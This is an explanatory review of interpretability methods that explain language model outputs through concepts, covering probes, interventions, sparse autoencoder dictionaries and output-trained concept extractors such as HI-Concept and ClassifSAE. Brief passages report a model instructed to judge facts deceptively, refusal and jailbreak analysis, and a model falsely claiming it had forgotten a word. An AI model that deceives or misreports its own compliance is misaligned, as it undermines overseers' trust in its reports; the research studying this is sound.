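# Explaining specific language model behaviours through the concepts that cause them

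## Behaviours, concepts and model activations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Engineers specify how the network learns but not what it learns, so nobody can look up why it refused one request and answered another, or why it rated one job applicant above a similar one. Interpretability research tries to find the reasons. Some explanations use concepts, which are high-level variables that a person can name, such as an applicant's gender or the harmfulness of a request. These explanations describe which concepts the output depends on and how it changes when their values change.

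*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates the study of a model's inputs and outputs from the study of the computation between them. Explaining a behaviour through concepts requires both, because the behaviour appears in the outputs, while the concepts, if the model represents them at all, are in its activations.

### Activations, directions and crowded neurons

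Those internal numbers are the activations. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and each layer then computes an update and adds it to what is already there. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the activations after layer ℓ are

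h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms. Because layers add to the vector, information from an early layer ("this person is a woman") can persist for later layers to use. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model common in interpretability experiments, has 32 layers, so a biography of 100 tokens produces 3,200 such vectors.

A vector of d numbers is a point in a space with d dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed combination of the coordinates. If φ is a direction of length one, the product φᵀh measures how far the activations h lie along it, and adding a positive multiple of φ to h moves them further along it. A feature is any direction or coordinate that a method has learned, whether or not it matches a nameable concept. Many methods rely on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues find good support for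 this in some cases and clear counterexamples in others, including representations spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

Few neurons in language models seem to stand for a single concept, where a neuron is one coordinate in an MLP's hidden layer. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes a 2023 attempt to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron, and a language model then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the description. Only 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Poor descriptions may explain some of the low scores, but much of the failure is probably due to the neurons themselves, many of which respond to several unrelated things.

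Superposition is the usual explanation for why single neurons respond to several concepts. A model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions cannot give each concept its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose red, green and blue are arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. Each colour has its own direction, but each coordinate is nonzero for at least two colours, so neither coordinate corresponds to a single colour. When only red is present, the reading along the green direction is −½, which a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes. When red and green occur together, each reads ½ instead of 1. Representing extra concepts therefore causes little error as long as few of them are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examines this trade-off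 in small networks, with five features in two dimensions, by varying how rarely the features occur.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed responses can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need. The cause hardly matters when explaining a behaviour, because the most active neurons will have mixed responses either way.

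### Behaviour classes and the income example

Model outputs vary in more detail than an explanation needs. For example, a model can decline a request in thousands of wordings. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups outputs into coarse categories called behaviour classes. Each input x has a label c, from 1 to m, for the class of output it elicits.

An expert can sort the outputs, for instance by counting every reply like "I am sorry" as a refusal. Alternatively, one can compute the probability of some output, such as "yes", for every input and group the probabilities with a clustering algorithm. The two approaches are easy to combine. To study refusal, Goyal and colleagues picked out common refusal phrases of Llama-3.1-8B, computed the probability of refusal for each prompt and clustered the prompts into three classes.

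In the running example, each prompt contains a short biography and an instruction asking the model whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose the probability of "yes" is high for lawyers and doctors and low for painters and teachers, whatever their gender, but for occupations in the middle, such as accountants and lecturers, it is higher when the biography describes a man than when it describes a woman. The probabilities then fall into four ranges, and each range is a behaviour class.

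| Occupation | Gender in the biography | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| High income (lawyer, doctor) | either | high |
| Middle income (accountant, lecturer) | man | upper middle |
| Middle income (accountant, lecturer) | woman | lower middle |
| Low income (painter, teacher) | either | low |

Goyal and colleagues only suppose this pattern and do not report it as a finding about any model. To test their method on the example, they take real biographies from BiasBios, a dataset with gender and occupation labels, and simulate the answers so that only gender and income level determine them. The correct explanation is therefore known in advance, and the method's output can be checked against it, but the simulated answers are not evidence that a real model judges incomes this way.

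In the example, the biography affects the behaviour only through gender and income level, which are the mediating concepts. Goyal and colleagues write this as c ⊥⊥ x | z, where z stands for the mediating concepts. This means that once the person's gender and income level are fixed, nothing else in the biography, such as a hobby or home town, adds information about the behaviour class.

How finely the classes are divided limits what an explanation can contain. If the analyst had recorded only whether "yes" was more likely than "no", male accountants might have been in the same class as the doctors, and the explanation would then have left out whatever distinguishes the two groups.

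### What the activations encode and what the model uses

For a biography that reads "She is a lawyer", an auditor might ask whether the activations encode her gender, whether the model uses it for this answer, and whether gender explains the model's answers over the whole set of biographies. The answer to the first question is almost certainly yes, because the pronoun is in the text. The answer to the second is no, since a male lawyer would have received the same high probability. The answer to the third is yes, because gender separates two of the four classes over the whole set. For a female accountant, the answer to all three is yes.

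The standard way to test whether activations encode a property is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from the activations. A linear probe for gender computes wᵀh + b, where h is the vector of activations and the weights w and constant b are learned in training. It outputs "woman" when the result is positive. High accuracy on biographies outside the training set shows that gender is decodable, meaning the activations contain enough information to recover it.

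The probe may well be as accurate on lawyers as on accountants, since both groups of biographies contain the same pronouns. But gender changes the model's answer only for accountants. A successful probe therefore doesn't establish that the model uses gender in its answer.

A probe can also score well by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which the experimenter gives words random labels and checks that the probe does much worse on them. Correlations in the data are harder to guard against. If most of the nurses in a dataset are women, a probe for gender can succeed partly by picking up occupation. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have taken a good score as a sign of several different things, including the quality of a representation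 and how easily information can be extracted from it, but that it is less clear what a good score actually shows.

### Interventions

To show that a model uses a concept, researchers must intervene by setting a concept, feature or activation to a chosen value and observing the output. The simplest intervention edits the text. For example, they can change only "she" to "he" in the accountant's biography and compare the probabilities of "yes". Other interventions act inside the model. Ablation removes a feature or component, steering adds a direction to the activations, and patching copies activations from one input into the computation for another.

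In 2021, Elazar and colleagues combined probing with intervention in a method they named amnesic probing. They used a linear probe to find the direction that carries a property, deleted that direction and measured how much the model's performance changed. If w is the direction, scaled to length one, the simplest deletion replaces the activation h with h − (wᵀh)w. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* as evidence that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the model's behaviour.

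In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that align with an existing linear probe for truth with the features that affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, to judge factual statements deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary), they ranked the same features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, far more than chance would give, but the other 88 features on the probe's list were not among the 100 that most affected the model's choice.

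They then deleted features from the model. Removing 16 that the lists shared flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing high-ranking features from the probe's list alone flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The model still answered with a valid "True" or "False" throughout, so the deletions had not just broken it. However, on statements that weren't used for the ranking, the difference narrowed to about 12 percent against 8.5 percent. The groups stayed in the same order across repeated runs, but the initial difference looks inflated, and it comes from one model on one task.

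Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped predictions, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from these tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that the variables probes can decode differ from those the model uses even in models of balanced brackets, where the experimenter can compute every relevant variable exactly.

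An intervention can show that the output depends on a component without showing what the component does. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging the region causes only a passing deficit. The immediate disruption comes partly from the shock to downstream circuits. In language models, an intervention can instead understate a component's role, because later components can partly compensate when an experimenter deletes an attention head. So if deleting the gender direction left the accountant's answer unchanged, that would not quite prove that the intact model ignores gender.

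### One answer or many

Most experiments report an average over many prompts, which is a poor guide to a single case. Suppose a third of the biographies describe people in middle-income occupations. Swapping the gender in every biography would then change the behaviour class for a third of them. That figure is correct for the model overall, but it doesn't show that gender had no effect on the lawyer's class and decided the accountant's.

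Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the same distinction for refusal. An experimenter may find that some change to the activations makes the model refuse more often over a set of test prompts. Someone investigating a particular jailbreak, a prompt that got the model to comply with a harmful request, wants to know which change would have made the model refuse that prompt, and this can't be determined from the average effect over the test prompts.

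### Faithful and plausible explanations

Readers cannot check an explanation by asking whether it sounds right. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it matches what produced the output. Suppose the model gives the female accountant a low probability of "yes" and, when asked why, answers that few accountants earn six figures. This explanation is plausible, but if changing "she" to "he" raises the probability, it is unfaithful because it leaves out a concept that affected the result. A suspicious reader can make the opposite mistake and blame gender for the model's answer about a painter, where gender had no effect in this example.

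Feldhus and Kopf conclude that free-text explanations from language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. A concept label on a feature carries the same risk. "Gender" may be a sensible name for what activates a feature, but the feature may still have no effect on the model's answer.

### Where the concepts should come from

In the income example, gender and occupation are given, but with a real model somebody has to find the concepts, and researchers disagree about where to start. Goyal and colleagues start from the behaviour. They train a concept extractor on the behaviour classes, without concept labels, so that it keeps what separates one class from another. Others first learn a large dictionary of features from the activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and then select the relevant ones. Goyal and colleagues object that someone must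 still work out what each feature means and which features affect the behaviour, and that the dictionary may split a concept such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". But the same dictionary can be used to explain any number of behaviours, including ones nobody had thought of when training it, whereas an extractor trained on four classes can learn only what distinguishes those four. The choice between the approaches depends largely on whether the concepts behind a given behaviour appear in a general dictionary as single features or are split across several.

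## The view that a general dictionary of features should come first

Researchers train general dictionaries on activations from ordinary text, before they have a particular behaviour to explain. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for this approach. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model.

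### The training objective

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes the activations h and computes a strength for each feature. The second, the decoder, adds up the features' directions in proportion to those strengths, which gives an approximation ĥ of the original activations:

f_i(h) = ReLU(e_i · h + b_i)

ĥ = b + f_1(h) d_1 + f_2(h) d_2 + … + f_F(h) d_F

Here e_i is the pattern that switches feature i on, d_i is the direction that the feature contributes, and b and the b_i are constants. The number of features, F, is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in h. Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise the average, over a large sample of text, of

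‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(h) ‖d_i‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. On its own it would give no reason to expect nameable features, because a dictionary with more features than coordinates can rebuild the same vector in countless ways. The second term, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every feature in use, and λ sets how much it adds. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

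The objective does not refer to behaviours or human concepts. Its users hope that the few parts that best rebuild the activations are the parts the model itself uses. Templeton and colleagues concede that the objective is only a proxy for interpretability and that they had no ground truth to optimise instead. Because the penalty grows with a feature's strength, training systematically understates feature strengths. A common variant, the Top-K SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

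Scaling Monosemanticity describes three dictionaries trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working ones.

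### From the dictionary to one behaviour

After training, the features are numbered directions without names. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual way to name them, which is to give a language model a small set of texts that activate a feature to different degrees and ask for a description of 10 to 20 tokens. The description can then be scored by how well a model predicts the activations from it, as was done for GPT-2 XL's neurons. The procedure is practical to repeat many thousands of times. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, used GPT-5 mini to describe 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model, from the 16 contexts that activated each one most.

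To explain a behaviour, the analyst next picks an output and ranks the features by their effect on it. The most active features are often the wrong ones, since many respond to punctuation or to particular words. Templeton and colleagues instead compared two possible next tokens, A and B, and computed an attribution for each feature:

a_i = f_i(h) × (d_i · g),

where g is the gradient of logit(A) − logit(B) with respect to h. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and the gradient measures how the difference between the two scores responds to small changes in the activations. The attribution estimates how much the difference would fall if feature i were switched off. In the income example, A would be "yes" and B would be "no". Because the estimate assumes a straight-line response, the analyst checks it by ablation, setting the feature to zero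 and running the rest of the model. That takes one run per feature and position, so attribution often serves to narrow the list first.

Their main demonstration uses the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", with Sacramento as A and Albany as B. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, the intermediate concepts one would expect. By activation alone, the Lakers feature ranked only 70th and the California feature 97th. Of the ten features with the highest attributions, eight were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. When they asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still ranked at the top while California and Los Angeles had little effect, so the ranking reflected more than the general subject.

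They call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the top features mostly described the input or the output and showed no interesting steps in between, perhaps because the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer.

Amplifying a feature tests its description against the feature's effect on the model's output. One feature fires on text about gender imbalances in professions. When asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unmodified model offered both "she" and "he". With the feature set to five times its maximum observed activation, the model recommended "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. This is good evidence about what the feature can do, but weaker evidence about ordinary answers, in which its activation never gets near that value.

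A ranking of features at one layer doesn't show how the Bryant feature leads to the California feature. A feature circuit adds those connections. Its nodes are features, often from several layers, and its links are estimates of how much one feature affects another or the output. Marks and colleagues (2025) call these sparse feature circuits, and Feldhus and Kopf credit them with automating the search. One application was gender bias in BiasBios, the dataset behind the income example. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, similarly map the computation for a particular prompt. In both projects people still interpreted the results by hand, and Feldhus and Kopf regard automatic description of whole circuits as an open problem.

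### The case for learning features first

Templeton and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a dictionary of features to a separate probe for each concept. The first is that a dictionary only has to be built once. Each new probe needs labelled examples of its concept, such as gender or deception, whereas finding the relevant features in a dictionary typically takes one or a few well-chosen prompts.

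A general dictionary may only have to be built once, but building it takes a lot of computing power, and the result is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the largest dictionary built for it had features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. "Scaling Monosemanticity" estimates that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. It also suggests that finding all the features in all the layers would take far more computing power than training the model did. Searching the dictionary takes work too. Marcílio-Jr and Eler argue that the bottleneck has shifted from learning features to finding the interesting ones, and they built a zoomable map of feature descriptions to help with this.

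The other reason is discovery, since an auditor who builds probes finds only what they thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to "forget" a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. Among the features active just before the answer was one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not actually forget it. They say they might not have predicted this feature's involvement. They also cite a model trained on the board game Othello, where researchers first looked for features meaning "black piece" and "white piece" but later found that the model tracked "current player's piece" and "other player's piece".

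I see no comparable objection to this second argument, because a method that starts from named concepts cannot by itself reveal an unnamed one.

 

Features can also suggest explanations of a dataset. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* cites features such as "mentions issues related to food safety", which predicted low restaurant ratings. But such a finding is about restaurants and reviewers. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a feature can be useful in a classifier without showing what the original model computes.

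Templeton and colleagues also compared their features with simple probe directions. For a few case studies, they took the positive and negative prompts they had used to find a feature and subtracted the activations for the negative prompts from those for the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most. In most cases, adding the direction also failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where steering with the feature had worked.

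This 2024 result comes from one model and very few examples per concept, conditions that favour a dictionary already trained on a huge sample of activations. Templeton and colleagues limit their conclusion to such cases and leave open whether the advantage matters in practice. Feldhus and Kopf cite later results from Smith and colleagues (2025), in which SAEs did worse than linear probes.

### When one concept becomes several features

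The 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude had one San Francisco feature. The 4-million one had two, and the 34-million one had eleven, each more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting, and the sparsity penalty helps explain it. Suppose the activations for a female accountant contain a "woman" direction and an "accountant" direction, both of length one and at right angles, each with strength 1. A dictionary that uses two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. With a single "female accountant" feature along the sum of the two directions, the penalty is √2 λ, about 1.41λ, and the activations are rebuilt equally well. A dictionary with enough room can therefore lower its penalty by adding features for common combinations.

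The "woman" feature may then fail to activate on female accountants, the people for whom gender changes the answer. If an auditor deleted the feature, the output would stay the same and gender would look irrelevant. This failure, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, is called feature absorption. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites a derivation by Dorrell (2026) that explains both splitting and absorption from the conditions an optimal dictionary must meet. It also mentions Matryoshka SAEs, which use a modified objective to counter absorption.

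Leask and colleagues (2025) obtained the split of "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a first. The first dictionary therefore had a single feature for Einstein, as does the 4-million-feature dictionary for Claude. But the size of the dictionary determines whether an analyst sees one concept or three, and the training objective doesn't establish which size is correct.

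Defenders can reply that an explanation may use several features at once. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together would pick out New York City. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask whether a group of features can all fire together on those inputs and no others. A single ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. Several features provide several boundaries, which together can enclose a smaller region.

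However, the enclosed region can't have a hole in it. If the activations for Paris are surrounded by those for other European cities, no combination of this kind can isolate "European cities other than Paris". Splitting therefore helps with some concepts but can't solve the problem for every hierarchy of general and specific concepts. The proofs also concern features that could exist, which training may not find.

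### When two dictionaries disagree

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce a different dictionary. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) cite two 2025 studies in which the same SAE design recovered very different features from the same data. They point out that "the same" intervention on a concept then changes the activations differently depending on the dictionary. Two auditors could each switch off their dictionary's gender feature, get different answers from the model, and have no obvious way to decide which dictionary to trust.

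*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates variation in feature directions across training runs from variation in the strengths that the encoder assigns to a given text. The directions can be fairly stable even when the strengths are not. This is a problem for explanations of single behaviours, because the attribution formula multiplies by the strength. The paper proposes an SAE whose independent training runs yield nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from order and sign. Even without a new design, an analyst can retrain the dictionary and check whether the features in an explanation reappear, which is a reasonable minimum before attributing an output to a particular feature.

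Some of the variation comes from the design of the SAE. In experiments on Pythia-160M, a small research model, Costa and Tolooshams found that constraining the encoder reduced the overlap between features that fire together. Part of a dictionary's geometry therefore reflects the SAE rather than the language model.

### When the description is wrong

A feature comes without a correct description to compare against, as *DECODE* (2026) emphasises, and researchers often inspect only about a hundred features by hand. They use automated scores to make up for this, but Heap and colleagues (2025) found that such scores can be high even for SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a feature may fire reliably on one word, and a description naming that word will predict it well. A good score therefore shows that the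 description fits the activations, but not that the network learned the concept, let alone that it uses it.

A feature's description also tends to be based on the examples that activate it most strongly, which can hide what else the feature responds to. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on every tiger and every car. Someone who checks it only on tigers will see that it fires on all of them, but will miss the cars unless they look at everything the feature fires on.

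A feature can also make the opposite error and fail to fire when its concept is present. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) took features whose labels described the content of a text and checked whether they still fired on the same meaning in another form. For English sentences reworded in English, they failed to fire in 14.8 percent of cases at layer 16 and 7.3 percent at layer 53. For Serbian versions, the rates were 21.0 and 30.1 percent. An inactive "woman" feature is therefore poor evidence that the model has no information about gender, especially outside English.

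Sometimes a feature's description cannot be checked. *Follow the Features* (2026) ranked features from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs, to choose training examples for language models. Three of its four top-ranked features had no recorded activations in Neuronpedia, the public database that supplies the descriptions, so nobody could check the top feature's label, "possessive 's".

These faults affect the label of a feature more than the measurement of its effect. If switching off a feature lowers the probability of "yes", that result holds even if the label is wrong. But attributing the answer to gender also requires the label "gender" to be correct, and switching off the feature doesn't show whether it is.

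Two proposed fixes rely less on example texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) translates a feature's direction directly into a description. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply a feature's direction by the model's matrix for turning activations into token scores, which shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models promote a coherent group of tokens by their criteria, which require the top tokens to be similar and the effect to be concentrated. The share depends on cutoffs they chose by inspection, but it suggests that many features have no simple meaning of this kind.

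Liu and Deng then tested the predictions by ablation in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each coherent feature with another of matched size that fired at the same position, and removed each in turn. In 88 to 100 percent of the pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the coherent feature changed the score of its predicted token more than removing the other feature did. The median changes ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Each test used the prompt that activated the feature most, so the effects on ordinary prompts may be smaller. The method also suits features that promote particular words. A gender feature might promote "she" and "her" but affect an income judgement only through later layers, so the auditor would still have to measure its effect on "yes".

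## The view that concepts should be trained on the model's output

An SAE's reconstruction error gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, regardless of how later layers use them. Suppose a biography's writing style shifts the activations a lot and the person's gender shifts them only slightly. A dictionary with limited capacity will represent style first, even if gender is what changes the answer to the income question. Several groups have therefore added the model's output to the training loss. The narrowest methods use a classifier's predictions on one task, while the broadest learns concepts that a second model can use to answer questions about what the first will do.

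### Ice cream and sunburn

*Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) proposed HI-Concept, an early method of this kind, for text classifiers. The paper begins with the analogy of ice cream sales, which predict sunburn because hot weather raises sales and also brings the strong ultraviolet light that causes sunburn. Banning ice cream would not prevent sunburn. A classifier's activations can likewise contain information that predicts the output without affecting it. The published version, *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a review that calls a film a "hot mess". Because "hot" often appears with "mess", a weather concept may predict negative reviews, although the classifier would give the same rating without that concept.

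Their main target was ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues published in 2020. ConceptSHAP already uses the output in training, but only to check that the concepts together are enough to reproduce it. It splits the classifier at one layer. If h is the vector of activations there and c_1 to c_n are the concept vectors, it computes

p_i = TH(h · c_i)

ĥ = g(p_1, …, p_n),

where TH sets small values to zero and g is a two-layer network that rebuilds the activations from the concept scores. Training adjusts the concept vectors and g until the rest of the classifier, ψ, makes nearly the same prediction from ĥ as from h. The name comes from the Shapley value, a formula for dividing credit among contributors, which Yeh and colleagues adapted to score the concepts.

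Zhao and colleagues object that concepts can pass this test and still have almost no effect one at a time. They define the impact of a concept on an input as the change in the prediction when the concept is set to zero:

I(c_i, x) = ψ(ĥ with c_i set to 0) − ψ(ĥ).

The impact of a set of concepts is the average size of this change over inputs and concepts. In the income example, a concept for golf might predict "yes" well because many of the lawyers' biographies mention golf. If the model doesn't use golf to produce its answer, the concept's impact should be close to zero.

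### The HI-Concept loss

HI-Concept keeps ConceptSHAP's architecture and trains it on four terms:

L = L_rec + L_reg + λ_e L_enc + λ_c L_cau.

ConceptSHAP has both the prediction term, L_rec, and the regularisation term, L_reg. L_rec is the cross-entropy between ψ(h) and ψ(ĥ), which is small when the rebuilt activations lead to the original prediction. L_reg pulls each concept vector towards its nearest activations and pushes the vectors apart, so that each concept corresponds to real examples and no two coincide.

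Zhao and colleagues added the other two terms. The auto-encoding term, L_enc, is the squared distance between h and ĥ divided by the number of coordinates, and it keeps the rebuilt activations close to ones the classifier produces. The causality term, L_cau, is the impact with a minus sign. During training, the program switches off randomly chosen concepts and measures how much the prediction changes, and a larger change gives a lower loss.

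Of the last two weights, Zhao and colleagues fix λ_e at 1 and tune λ_c. They report that a higher λ_c usually raises impact but lowers the share of predictions that the reconstruction recovers. Because these aims conflict, they switch on the causality term only halfway through training, once the network can rebuild the activations. They also exempt one "context" concept from the causality term. This concept helps with reconstruction, and they don't use it after training.

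They tested the method on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and AG-News, a set of news articles on four topics, using ten concepts for each. For a small transformer that they trained from scratch on IMDB, the average impact was 0.150 with HI-Concept and 0.031 with ConceptSHAP. HI-Concept's reconstruction recovered 88.8 percent of the transformer's predictions, and ConceptSHAP's recovered 84.4 percent. For BERT, an early Google language model, the average impact on AG-News was 0.058 with HI-Concept and 0.025 with ConceptSHAP. But for the transformer on AG-News, another baseline had a higher impact than HI-Concept, 0.049 against 0.045.

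In one example from AG-News, BERT classified an article about the American basketball team's game against Spain as sports, although it was labelled world news. ConceptSHAP's top concept highlighted phrases such as "as expected" and "on thursday". HI-Concept's top concept highlighted "dream team", "game" and the names of countries, which are a more believable reason for the error.

### Measured and manufactured impact

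A loss that rewards impact might itself create the impact that is reported. That impact is a property of the reconstruction, which depends on g, a network that is not part of the classifier.

The method can assign a high impact to a concept that does not affect the model's prediction. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, E and Z, which are equal on every training text, and the later layers read only Z. A concept that reads E has the score p = E, and g can rebuild both numbers exactly by outputting (p, p). Switching off the concept changes the rebuilt activations from (1, 1) to (0, 0), which changes the prediction, so the concept has a high impact. Yet setting E to zero in the real activations would not change the prediction, because the later layers do not read E. The loss favours Z over E only through texts on which the two differ, and such texts are rare when the correlation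 is strong.

Zhao and colleagues freeze everything except the concept vectors after they switch on the causality term, so training can't reshape g to exaggerate a concept's effect. But the vectors can still move to wherever g is most sensitive, and the example above requires no change to g.

Their own results suggest that some of the impact comes from the loss. For BERT on AG-News, they trained the method with and without the causality term. Both versions recovered 99.9 percent of BERT's predictions, but the average impact was 0.058 with the term and 0.029 without it. BERT was the same in both cases, so it can't account for the difference alone. When they left out the prediction term instead, recovery fell to 68 percent, yet removing a concept changed the recovery rate by 17.4 points on average, more than in the full method. They conclude that the results without the prediction term can't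 be trusted. Removing a concept can therefore cause a large change even when the reconstruction misrepresents the classifier.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test on synthetic images, where the true causes were known. Each image contained some of 15 shapes, five of which determined the labels, and the experimenters could make other shapes appear with those five more often than chance. At the strongest correlation, removing one of HI-Concept's concepts changed recovery by 12.2 points, compared with 6.0 for ConceptSHAP. They take the widening gap as support for their argument. But with no added correlation the figures were already 9.4 and 6.1, so about half of the largest gap existed when there were no misleading correlations to remove.

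Another of their experiments suggests a different way to get a high score. They rebuilt the activations of T5, a Google model that answers by generating text, from HI-Concept's ten AG-News concepts, adding the most important ones first. The reconstruction recovered none of T5's original answers with five concepts, half with six, and 99 percent with seven. Random guessing among the four topics would have matched about a quarter of the answers, so the incomplete reconstructions probably made T5 produce words that weren't topics. If so, removing a concept has a large effect because it breaks the model, and the size of that effect is poor evidence of whether T5 uses the concept to choose between sports and business.

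A concept's low impact can also be misleading. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data into its main directions of variation, reproduced 99.99 percent of the AG-News transformer's predictions from ten components. Removing one component changed that figure by only 0.03 points on average. The components evidently duplicate one another's information about the class, so each looks unimportant on its own.

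The best evidence that HI-Concept finds something real is a human study in the 2024 version, which doesn't depend on the impact score. Participants guessed which topic the model had assigned to 100 news articles. They were right 72.5 percent of the time unaided, 80.5 percent with HI-Concept's highlights and keywords, and 68.5 percent with ConceptSHAP's. But good keywords can help a reader guess a topic whether or not the model relies on them, so the study is better evidence that the concepts are useful than that they are causes. A direct test would remove a concept's direction from the original activations, without passing them through g, and run the rest of the classifier.

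Some researchers avoid the problem by building a new classifier. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, argue that no method applied after training can guarantee that a model uses the concepts found. Their classifier, ECO-Concept, learns its own concepts and computes its answer using only a weighted sum of their total activations. It matched RoBERTa, a conventional language model, on IMDB, with both reaching 93.7 percent accuracy. But ECO-Concept explains only its own answers, so it could not show why Llama rated a female accountant below a male one, even if it gave the same ratings.

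### Training an SAE together with a classifier

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) describe ClassifSAE, an SAE trained using the model's output, in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. They train it on 10,000 to 100,000 texts from a single classification task, using only each text's activations at the token right before the model gives its label.

A small classifier receives only part of the SAE's list of feature strengths, z_class, and learns to predict the label that the language model gave. It learns the model's label even where that label is wrong, since the aim is to explain the model. Features that help to predict the label therefore collect in z_class, while the others handle the rest of the reconstruction. The full loss is

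L = λ_1 L_SAE + λ_2 L_class + λ_3 L_sparse.

L_SAE is mainly the reconstruction error of a Top-K SAE, and L_class is the classifier's prediction error. L_sparse penalises features that are active on more than a chosen share of the texts, which Le Bail and colleagues set at 10 percent. They added this term because, without it, some features fired on much of the dataset and were strongly correlated with one another.

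ClassifSAE has an advantage over HI-Concept for testing a concept. Its decoder adds up feature directions, so switching off one feature subtracts exactly that feature's direction from the rebuilt activations. The measured effect therefore comes from a direction that an analyst can inspect. The feature's description may still be wrong, because the encoder may respond to golf while the decoder adds a direction for "lawyer", but the analyst can compare the two. The small classifier doesn't allow this check, because it learns whatever predicts the label, including things merely correlated with it.

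Le Bail and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks and seven language models, with 20 concepts each. They switched off each concept on the texts where it was active and counted how often the predicted label changed.

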